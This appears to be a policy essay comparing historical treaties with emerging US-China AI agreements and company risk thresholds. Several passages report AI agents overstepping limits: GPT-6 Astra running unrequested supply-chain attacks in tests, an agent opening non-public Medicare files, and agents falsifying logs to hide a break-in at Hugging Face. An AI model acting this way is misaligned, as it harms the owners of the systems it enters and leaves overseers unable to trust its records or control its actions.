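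The thresholds faced a harder test in 2026, when models approached some of them. In February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds. An earlier version had named the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a serious risk, but left the exact threshold and safeguards for later. Anterola and colleagues found that the new version dropped the category, although the company still tested for it. Within months, the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

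Anthropic also gave up its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and it reasons much like a government in the two-player game that expects its rival to race. In the company's defence, a pledge it no longer meant to keep would have misled governments, and the new policy requires public reports on risk. But the change shows how easily a company can withdraw a unilateral promise when keeping it would hurt the company.

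A company also decides for itself whether its model has crossed a risk threshold. In June, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgement may be right, but a rival government would have little reason to trust it.

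OpenAI kept its thresholds, and in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its new model GPT-6 Astra, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

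On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The release began two days later. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. These pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the cyber threshold was probably not the only reason for them.

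This is better evidence for conditional commitments than Anthropic's revision. OpenAI announced that its own product was dangerous and restricted it, at some commercial cost. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged the results and chose the restrictions. In July, Anterola and colleagues had found no equivalent of the Critical level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so those companies could have built a similar model without a matching obligation.

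Outside testers can find risks that a company's threshold does not cover. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for an earlier model was 6.3%. A threshold based only on skill would miss this change in how the model uses its skill.

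Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. A delayed release would be evidence against the sceptics only if the company delayed it to comply with an agreement between states, and OpenAI was following its own judgement.

Governments could correct some of these weaknesses by requiring the same tests from every developer, letting an outside body see the results, and demanding several months' notice before anyone changes a threshold. This would also reduce the pressure on careful companies to copy careless ones. The temptation to withdraw would remain, but rivals would at least have time to respond.

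### A trigger for speed

Fast capability gains are the hardest risk to prepare for, but companies' thresholds for them may be easier to combine than their thresholds for misuse. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. Evaluators would choose a measure of progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. Anterola and colleagues think this threshold already covers the wording used by all three leading companies. Governments could accept it without agreeing on a forecast, because it depends only on progress that has already happened.

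Suppose Alta and Borea agree that the length of tasks AI agents can complete normally doubles every four months. They also agree that if it starts to double every two months, companies must report how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and inspectors will begin to check how much computing power the companies use. Alta can agree to this because it expects the faster doubling never to happen.

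The measure could fail when the governments need it. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours with its present tasks, and an early version of Mythos had already reached at least that level by spring 2026. The governments would need harder tasks or a second measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests. In the data that the United Nations panel's members reproduce, the best score on the index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards.

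Confirming that progress has sped up also takes time. If evaluators need six months of results to be sure that the doubling time has fallen from four months to two, the length of tasks AI can complete will have grown eightfold by then, compared with less than threefold on the old trend. Governments could act on weaker evidence, but they would have more false alarms.

A trigger is also useless if nobody has prepared the response, including the methods for checking computing power. Some preparation therefore has to happen before any trigger is met, which requires governments to share at least a weak belief about speed. For a government that accepts the superforecasters' 8% chance that six years of progress will soon take only two, a $1 billion programme to prepare would be worth its cost if it prevented more than $12.5 billion of damage when the acceleration came. A government could reasonably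 refuse to pay its share only if it put the chance well below 8% or doubted that the programme would work.

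## What earlier agreements between rivals achieved

Governments made conditional commitments long before AI policy. When they adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they promised to control activities that damage the ozone layer "should it be found" that such activities had harmful effects, though they did not yet agree that any did. Rival states have also agreed on rules for encounters between warships, warnings of nuclear accidents, a ban on biological weapons and norms for cyberspace. They kept some of these promises and broke others.

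### A treaty before the science was settled

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, break up high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ten years later nobody had measured a clear global loss. The United States had banned most CFC sprays, but the European Community, home to several large producers, resisted further limits.

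The Vienna Convention left that dispute open. According to the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2019), the parties agreed to study the chemistry of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and possible substitutes for harmful substances. They did not limit any chemical, but they agreed on how to add limits later through separate protocols. If consensus failed, two thirds of a protocol's voting members could amend it. To protect commercial secrets, any body that received confidential data had to combine it with other data before passing it on. A similar rule might help companies report AI incidents.

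Two months after the signing, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The cause was still in dispute when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, with ten extra years for developing countries. Soviet negotiators obtained a clause that let their country finish factories already in its five-year plan.

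Those cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. But the protocol required a scientific assessment at least every four years, and it let a large majority tighten the schedule for everyone without a new round of ratification. Members used this procedure in 1990 to agree to end CFC consumption by 2000, and again in 1992 to move the deadline for wealthy members forward to 1996. Developing countries ended their consumption by 2010, with help from a fund that has spent about four billion dollars. States have phased out around 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. In 2022, the protocol's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

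Self-interest explains much of this. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reproduces an American government estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,363 billion. On those figures, it had no reason to cheat even if every other country did. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could also hope to sell substitutes. Members had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which gave them a reason to join.

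Downs and colleagues suspect that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. That is plausible for the first cuts, but less so for developing countries, where consumption was still growing when governments accepted a complete phase-out. Not everyone complied. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air samples to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities tightened enforcement.

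*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) calls shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition" for progress on problems such as climate change. The ozone talks suggest a weaker condition. Governments needed a plausible theory of the danger, a trusted way to test it, and a procedure for acting on the results, but they could sign before the results were in. However, the main dispute in those talks was between the United States and its European allies, so the case is better evidence about scientific uncertainty than about military rivalry.

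### Rules for hostile navies

The Soviet and American navies were hostile throughout the Cold War. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites an estimate that air incidents between 1945 and 1960 killed more than 200 American airmen. As the Soviet fleet grew in the 1960s, its ships began to bump American ships and interfere with aircraft carriers. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes at a carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

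The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a White House memo (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), helps explain the speed. It reports that the first session went well partly because the Soviets were willing to postpone the questions that the American delegation had no authority to discuss, mostly about encounters between aircraft.

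Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, commanders must avoid collisions and must not simulate attacks or shine lights onto the bridges of the other side's ships. The two navies usually give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises, pass complaints through naval attachés and meet once a year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. The agreement also requires a ship watching another to keep "a distance which avoids the risk of collision", without setting a minimum in metres, as quoted in the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016).

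Pedrozo, citing another author, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. A review published by the Naval Historical Foundation mentions a list of over 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016, including encounters with China. That is only about seven a year, so the two counts must use different definitions. Redden and Saunders found that incidents declined in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, and rose again with a huge Soviet exercise in 1970. Some of the later decline might therefore have happened anyway.

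Better evidence comes from crises. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight violations against one of its ships in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing the annual meeting (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). A Pentagon lawyer objected that a postponement would let Moscow claim the agreement had lapsed, and argued that the United States should raise its complaints at the meeting. The US delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the lavish entertainment.

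The agreement also changed behaviour. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes American admirals who said the harassment stopped after the United States protested through the agreed channel. John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, said that year that after Soviet officers complained, the Americans had changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

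According to Redden and Saunders, the two sides reached the agreement because political tension was easing, both feared escalation, and each now had surveillance ships that the other could harass. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that his admirals worried about the inexperience of their own young captains. This matches the two-player game, in which a government's restraint depends on the risk that the government itself adds. Privacy also helped. An American diplomat quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute recalled that a Soviet admiral admitted, at a meeting away from the press, that one of his pilots had broken the rules.

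This history comes largely from one side. In a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney (2019) points out that the book uses almost no Russian sources. The historian Yuan Zhang gave a less admiring account in a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, in which the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". That seems fair, but avoiding collisions between nuclear-armed ships is still worthwhile.

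The agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. It covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed. The United States and China have had a similar problem. They set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998, but a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, and Chinese vessels nearly caused another collision in 2009. Redden and Saunders conclude that the existing rules were adequate, but that China sometimes ignored them to make American surveillance near its coast more dangerous, and so less attractive. Pedrozo adds that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not bind.

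### Warnings after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of the 28th, after alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant over 1,000 kilometres away. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force a month later.

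The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information that would help others limit the harm. The convention sets no standards for running reactors safely. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those too.

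The speed had two causes. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, needed to repair his government's reputation, and within three weeks of the accident he called for a warning system. The IAEA also already had a draft to work from, because its experts had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in January 1985. These had attracted little interest until the disaster. Scientists and officials could likewise prepare a text on AI incidents before governments want one.

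Governments have had few chances to test the convention, because serious nuclear accidents are rare. After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima plant, Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for better information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident and no country gave notice of one. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report the release.

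Giving a warning is much easier than halting production, but an embarrassed government has reason to delay. The convention works partly because neighbouring countries can measure radiation themselves, which makes delay risky. Governments can't rely on such detection with AI, because an agent that copies itself to a foreign server may go unnoticed there. A hotline also doesn't help if nobody answers, as American officers have found with their military line to China.

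### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach may consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

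President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, when his advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. For the United States, the treaty was therefore close to the easy promise that sceptics describe. Soviet leaders judged differently and, within about two years of signing, set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

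In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and asked for an explanation in 1980, but they could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet story plausible. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992, almost twenty years after the breach began.

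Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned. Soviet generals wanted the weapons and might have continued regardless. But without inspections, Soviet scientists had no reason to doubt what they were told, so American compliance did little to encourage restraint.

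Attempts to repair the Biological Weapons Convention have mostly failed. American, British and Russian officials agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years. Negotiators then spent six years on an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose American companies' secrets and would still miss cheating, because a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant. The treaty has still had some value as a norm. More than 180 states belong to it, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons.

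### Norms for cyberspace

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, states should not intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack another state's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their own territory for wrongful cyber operations. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report, and in 2021 all UN members reaffirmed the norms.

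Also in December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military officers over that attack and over NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused damage worldwide that the White House estimated at $10 billion. In 2024 the United States and its allies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. The United States, for its part, had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid, *The New York Times* reported in 2019.

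The governments could easily endorse the norms because they had left out the difficult matters. The norms did not ban espionage or settle when a cyber operation breaks international law. A new expert group tried to clarify the law in 2017 and failed, partly because its members disagreed about the rights to self-defence and countermeasures. A government can therefore hack into a foreign power station, leave everything running, and say that it has damaged nothing.

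The norms have been of some use. Governments now cite them when they publicly accuse another state, and since 2024 officials have had a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents. Governments may also have considered attacks and then decided against them without outsiders knowing. But the record gives little reason to think that a voluntary norm stops a government from using a capability it values.

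### Why states kept some promises

The table compares the agreements on four features. "Gain from complying alone" is the benefit a state gets from keeping its promise even if others break theirs.

| Agreement | Can others detect a breach? | Cost of compliance | Gain from complying alone | Provision for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, if it is large: air samples show undeclared production | Moderate, and lower as substitutes improved | High, at least for the United States | Regular assessments; a majority can speed up cuts |
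| Incidents at sea | Yes: the other crew is watching | Low | Fairly high: a careful captain has fewer accidents | Annual meetings |
| Nuclear accidents | Usually: radiation crosses borders | Low, apart from embarrassment | Low: most of the benefit goes to neighbours | Amendments possible, but no regular review |
| Biological weapons | Rarely, without a defector or an accident | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Low for a state that wants the weapons | Reviews about every five years, by consensus |
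| Cyberspace | Often, but proving who did it can take years | High: states give up useful operations | Low | Repeated UN talks, by consensus |

States kept their promises best when complying served their own interests and others could see a breach. Detection alone was not enough. Everyone could see the power cuts in Ukraine, and American sailors could see the Chinese vessels blocking their way, but in both cases the country responsible apparently gained more than it lost by causing the danger.

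Some members of a treaty also had to give up more than others to comply. American and Soviet leaders agreed to the same terms on biological weapons, but only the Soviet leaders were giving up something they wanted. Terms that seem undemanding to their drafters may therefore be hard to keep for the party whose conduct matters most. A good test of a proposed AI clause is to ask which government would lose the most by keeping it, and whether anyone could detect a violation by that government.

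### What the three AI risks have in common with these cases

Misuse by criminals resembles the ozone problem in that a government can protect its own citizens even if other governments do nothing, for example by making its developers test whether their models help with bioweapons. But one careless country can undo much of the benefit, because a criminal needs only one unprotected model, whereas a single factory making CFCs does limited harm to the atmosphere. An agreement on misuse by governments would be closer to the cyber norms, because states that endorsed a ban on AI-assisted attacks against infrastructure would probably keep preparing such attacks in secret.

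A developer that protects its model weights benefits whatever its rivals do, so a shared security standard could work without much enforcement. A promise not to steal the other side's weights would be harder to sustain, because the thief gains a great deal and the victim may never notice. For handling incidents, the naval agreement may be a better model than the nuclear one. American and Chinese security engineers could meet privately once a year to review cases in which one country's AI agents had entered the other's systems. Agents don't display their nationality as warships do, so the engineers would first have to agree on where an agent came from. The agreement would also have to cover private companies, or it would have the same gap that Pedrozo found in rules that bind only navies.

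Fast capability gains have most in common with biological weapons, because a company can train or use a powerful model in private and the same model can serve medicine or war. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, says that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", but that rivals may share an interest in safety. AI is somewhat easier to monitor than microbiology, at least while training requires so many chips that it needs large data centres.

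The ozone treaties offer the best design for this risk, because their members could tighten the rules as evidence arrived. The difficulty is speed, since the first limits, agreed in Montreal, came thirty months after the Vienna Convention. The capacity of AI agents would grow by a factor of about 20 to 180 in that time, at the pace the UN's AI panel estimated. An AI agreement would therefore need its first limits, or at least the triggers for them, in the original text.

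### Whether the cases fit the conclusion too well

The five cases include both the ozone treaties, which a supporter of partial agreement would choose as an example, and the ban on biological weapons, which a sceptic would choose. This avoids the crudest bias, but all five agreements are famous, and the comparison leaves out proposals that rivals never signed, such as the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. With only five cases and four features, any pattern could easily be partly coincidence.

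Comparisons within a single case are more reliable, because more of the background stays the same. The Soviet and American navies mostly kept to their rules on the high seas but collided in disputed waters. Chemical and biological weapons provide another comparison. The 1993 convention banning chemical weapons has inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, but within a few years inspectors had identified its government as responsible for several attacks. By contrast, the full scale of the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for about 15 years. Neither comparison holds everything else equal. Chemical stockpiles, for example, are larger and easier to find than cultures of bacteria.

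In 2022, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance as the main exceptions. Enforcement was the only design feature they found that might improve results in other areas. The review covers few agreements like the naval one, which aimed at safety and relied on complaints between professionals. Still, the Montreal Protocol's success was unusual, so it is a poor basis for expecting an AI agreement to do as well.

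### Whether narrow agreements grow

Supporters hope that a partial agreement will lead to a stronger one, while critics fear that governments will sign it and stop there. The five earlier agreements developed in different ways.

The ozone treaties are the clearest example of agreements that expanded over time. In 1985 members accepted little more than a duty to do research, and five years later they agreed to end CFC consumption. In 2016 they extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which barely affect ozone but warm the climate. Each step made the next one easier, because companies that had invested in substitutes wanted their competitors to face the same rules.

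The two sides built on the naval agreement but never went on to limit their fleets. In 1973 they added a ban on simulated attacks against merchant ships, and in 1989 they signed a further agreement on dangerous military activities. When Moscow proposed restrictions on naval exercises in straits and busy shipping lanes, Washington refused because it depended on the sea to reach its allies. The original agreement still lasted. According to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), American and Russian officers held their annual consultation in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea.

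After the warning convention, governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, under which they review each other's safety reports but face no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a stricter rule for reactor design, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. States that endorsed the cyber norms have agreed on a permanent UN forum to discuss them, but the list still has 11 norms, all voluntary.

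None of these agreements clearly prevented a deeper one that the parties could have reached. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in its biological laboratories in 1972, so the alternative to a weak ban was probably no ban. Members also promised in the treaty to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, which eventually led to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a more troubling precedent. American and Soviet negotiators wanted to end all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's explosions, but allowed underground tests. Radioactive fallout declined, and so did public pressure for a complete ban. Both countries then carried out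 more tests than they had before the treaty. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

AI negotiators could make the same trade without noticing. An agreement on fraud and cyberattacks might reduce the harms that voters see, which would also reduce the pressure to deal with models that companies use only for their own research. The Montreal Protocol suggests that the first agreement should set a date for the next decision, require members to consider an assessment, and include a voting rule that prevents any one government from blocking the result. Rivals will resist the voting rule most. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a rule for refrigerants but never for their weapons.

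## The US-China talks as a test

Since 2023, American and Chinese officials have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and to warn each other about AI incidents. They have not agreed on any limit to what their AI companies may build. The talks are a demanding test of partial agreement because the two governments distrust each other and are competing over the same technology.

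### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official dialogue began with a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan CGAIG, a research centre on AI governance in Shanghai. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who took part told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls.

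The governments' own statements fit that description. Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and by naming China it made misuse another grievance between the two governments rather than a shared risk.

The American participants disagree about why the Chinese side showed so little interest in loss of control. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders cared more about applying AI in industry than about building artificial general intelligence, so the danger seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts this. He thinks Chinese developers follow American work closely and have fallen behind because they lack computing power. New evidence of danger could change Chinese priorities if Sullivan is right, but if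 Remler is right, Chinese negotiators will probably keep raising the subject of chips whatever the evidence.

MacCarthy and Schonander conclude from the Geneva talks that each delegation should combine senior officials with technical experts, and that export controls, open-source policy and access to American models should stay off the agenda.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. Under that wording, a government could let an AI system analyse radar data and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. The commitment is therefore narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The United States had already made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it gave up nothing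 new in Lima. China had not joined that promise and may therefore have conceded slightly more.

### How the talks resumed

The Trump administration returned to the dialogue in spring 2026, after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. Just before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI with China, like those it had in other fields, though nobody had decided how formal it would be. A month earlier, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American frontier models and strip out their safety protections.

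On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs.

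The two governments described the Beijing summit differently, however. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". The Americans promoted deals while the Chinese promoted a doctrine, and they meant different things by "stability".

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that officials planned to hold the first AI talks of Trump's presidency that September. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators suspicious of the plan. They thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter controls to follow. Tsinghua CISS complained that China had not publicly set out its own aims for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of the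 agenda.

### One agreement with two names

The negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set up the AI dialogue there and held its first session. That session therefore took place before the two presidents announced the dialogue.

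ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised a channel for "AI incidents". The quoted sentences are otherwise almost identical.

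The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI, which Trump prefers. The Chinese list of eight outcomes, which El Imparcial's *China y Estados Unidos Alcanzan Ocho Resultados y Entendimientos* (2026) reproduces in Spanish, refers only to AI and includes no agreement on terminology. American officials use SI for the technology in general, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. But someone who took "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense could argue that no SI incident has ever happened, so nobody has anything to report yet.

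The announcements gave almost no details of how the channel would work. Before the summit, Bessent had said the two sides were discussing rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). But the White House did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents it was for. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

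The AI negotiators, Bessent and He, also lead the trade talks, and the commerce ministry describes the AI dialogue as part of that process. Regular trade meetings give them frequent chances to discuss AI, but a dispute over tariffs could stop both sets of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls off the agenda, which will be hard because the same negotiators handle trade.

Neither president treated the dialogue as a step towards regulation. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Days later, Guo said China was ready to continue the talks, but he also wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)).

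### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Bessent gave a speech on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again. He said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The source is a news aggregator's article, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), so the quoted words may not be exact. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military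 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes to Xi the view that both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not report that the two leaders agreed on this.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
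|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Yes, as the SI Dialogue | Yes, as the AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel (September) | Yes | Yes |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September) | Agreed, according to the White House | Absent from the list of outcomes |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump, in an interview; undefined | Not mentioned |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Not mentioned; Xi called for human control of AI in general |
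| Exchange of testing practices (November) | Bessent expected it before the meeting | Not mentioned |

Both governments have confirmed only the first two items in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a new session of the AI dialogue, though both governments had promised one by the end of November.

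In the same interview, Bessent first described the military understanding as covering "any military decisions that SI makes", then narrowed it to "major military actions". Some warships have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would forbid these guns, while the second would not. The word "involved" is just as vague, since it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets.

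Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless armies define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thinks China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to keep human involvement brief.

The understanding is still mild evidence against the sceptics' argument about changes of government. Biden accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the administration that revoked his main AI order now claims to have extended the same idea to other weapons. But China has not confirmed the extension, and neither side could easily check whether the other was complying.

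### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete measure both governments have accepted. To work, it needs companies that notice and report incidents, a shared definition of an incident, a threshold for calling, people to take the call, and a way to protect secrets. A breach in Australia shows where such a system is likely to fail.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Australia is not part of the US-China channel, so suppose the same thing had happened to a Chinese health insurer.

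OpenAI found out about the breach at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and the insurer heard after 84 days. A hotline cannot shorten the time before detection. If OpenAI had told Washington within 72 hours of finding out, and Washington had called Beijing immediately, the insurer would have heard 47 to 77 days after the breach. That is one to five weeks sooner, but still too late to stop the agent.

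Developers could find such breaches earlier by recording every outside system that their agents contact and reviewing the records, but the records have to be kept where the agents can't reach them. VOA cites a Reuters report that the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that offers logs as proof that a breach was an accident would therefore have to show that no person or agent had altered them.

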